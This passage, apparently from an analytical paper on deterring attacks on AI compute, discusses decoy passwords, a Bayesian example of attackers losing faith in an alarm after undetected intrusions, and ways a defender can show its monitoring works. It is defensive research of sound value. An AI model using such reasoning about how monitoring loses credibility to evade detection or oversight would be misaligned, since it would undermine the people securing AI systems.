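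Defenders can raise η by planting decoys, such as fake passwords that no legitimate user would touch and that trigger an alert when someone tries them. Graber warns that the possibility of detection deters less and less unless detection is "sometimes real and visible". The warning goes beyond the model, whose agents do not learn from what happens to others. The incident makes the concern plausible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, about a week after activity on the message board had wound down, so the attackers never saw anyone caught.

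Such a threat could wear off quickly. Suppose an Attacker thinks an alarm is equally likely to be good, catching 80% of attacks, or poor, catching 5% (own example). After seeing one attack go undetected, the Attacker should put the chance that the alarm is good at about 17%, and after a second, at about 4%.

The Defender can counter this without destroying anything, by publishing evidence of the intrusions it detects, including failed ones, or by locking a few processors when someone touches a decoy and unlocking them afterwards. This would show that the alarm works, but not that the Defender would set off the explosives.
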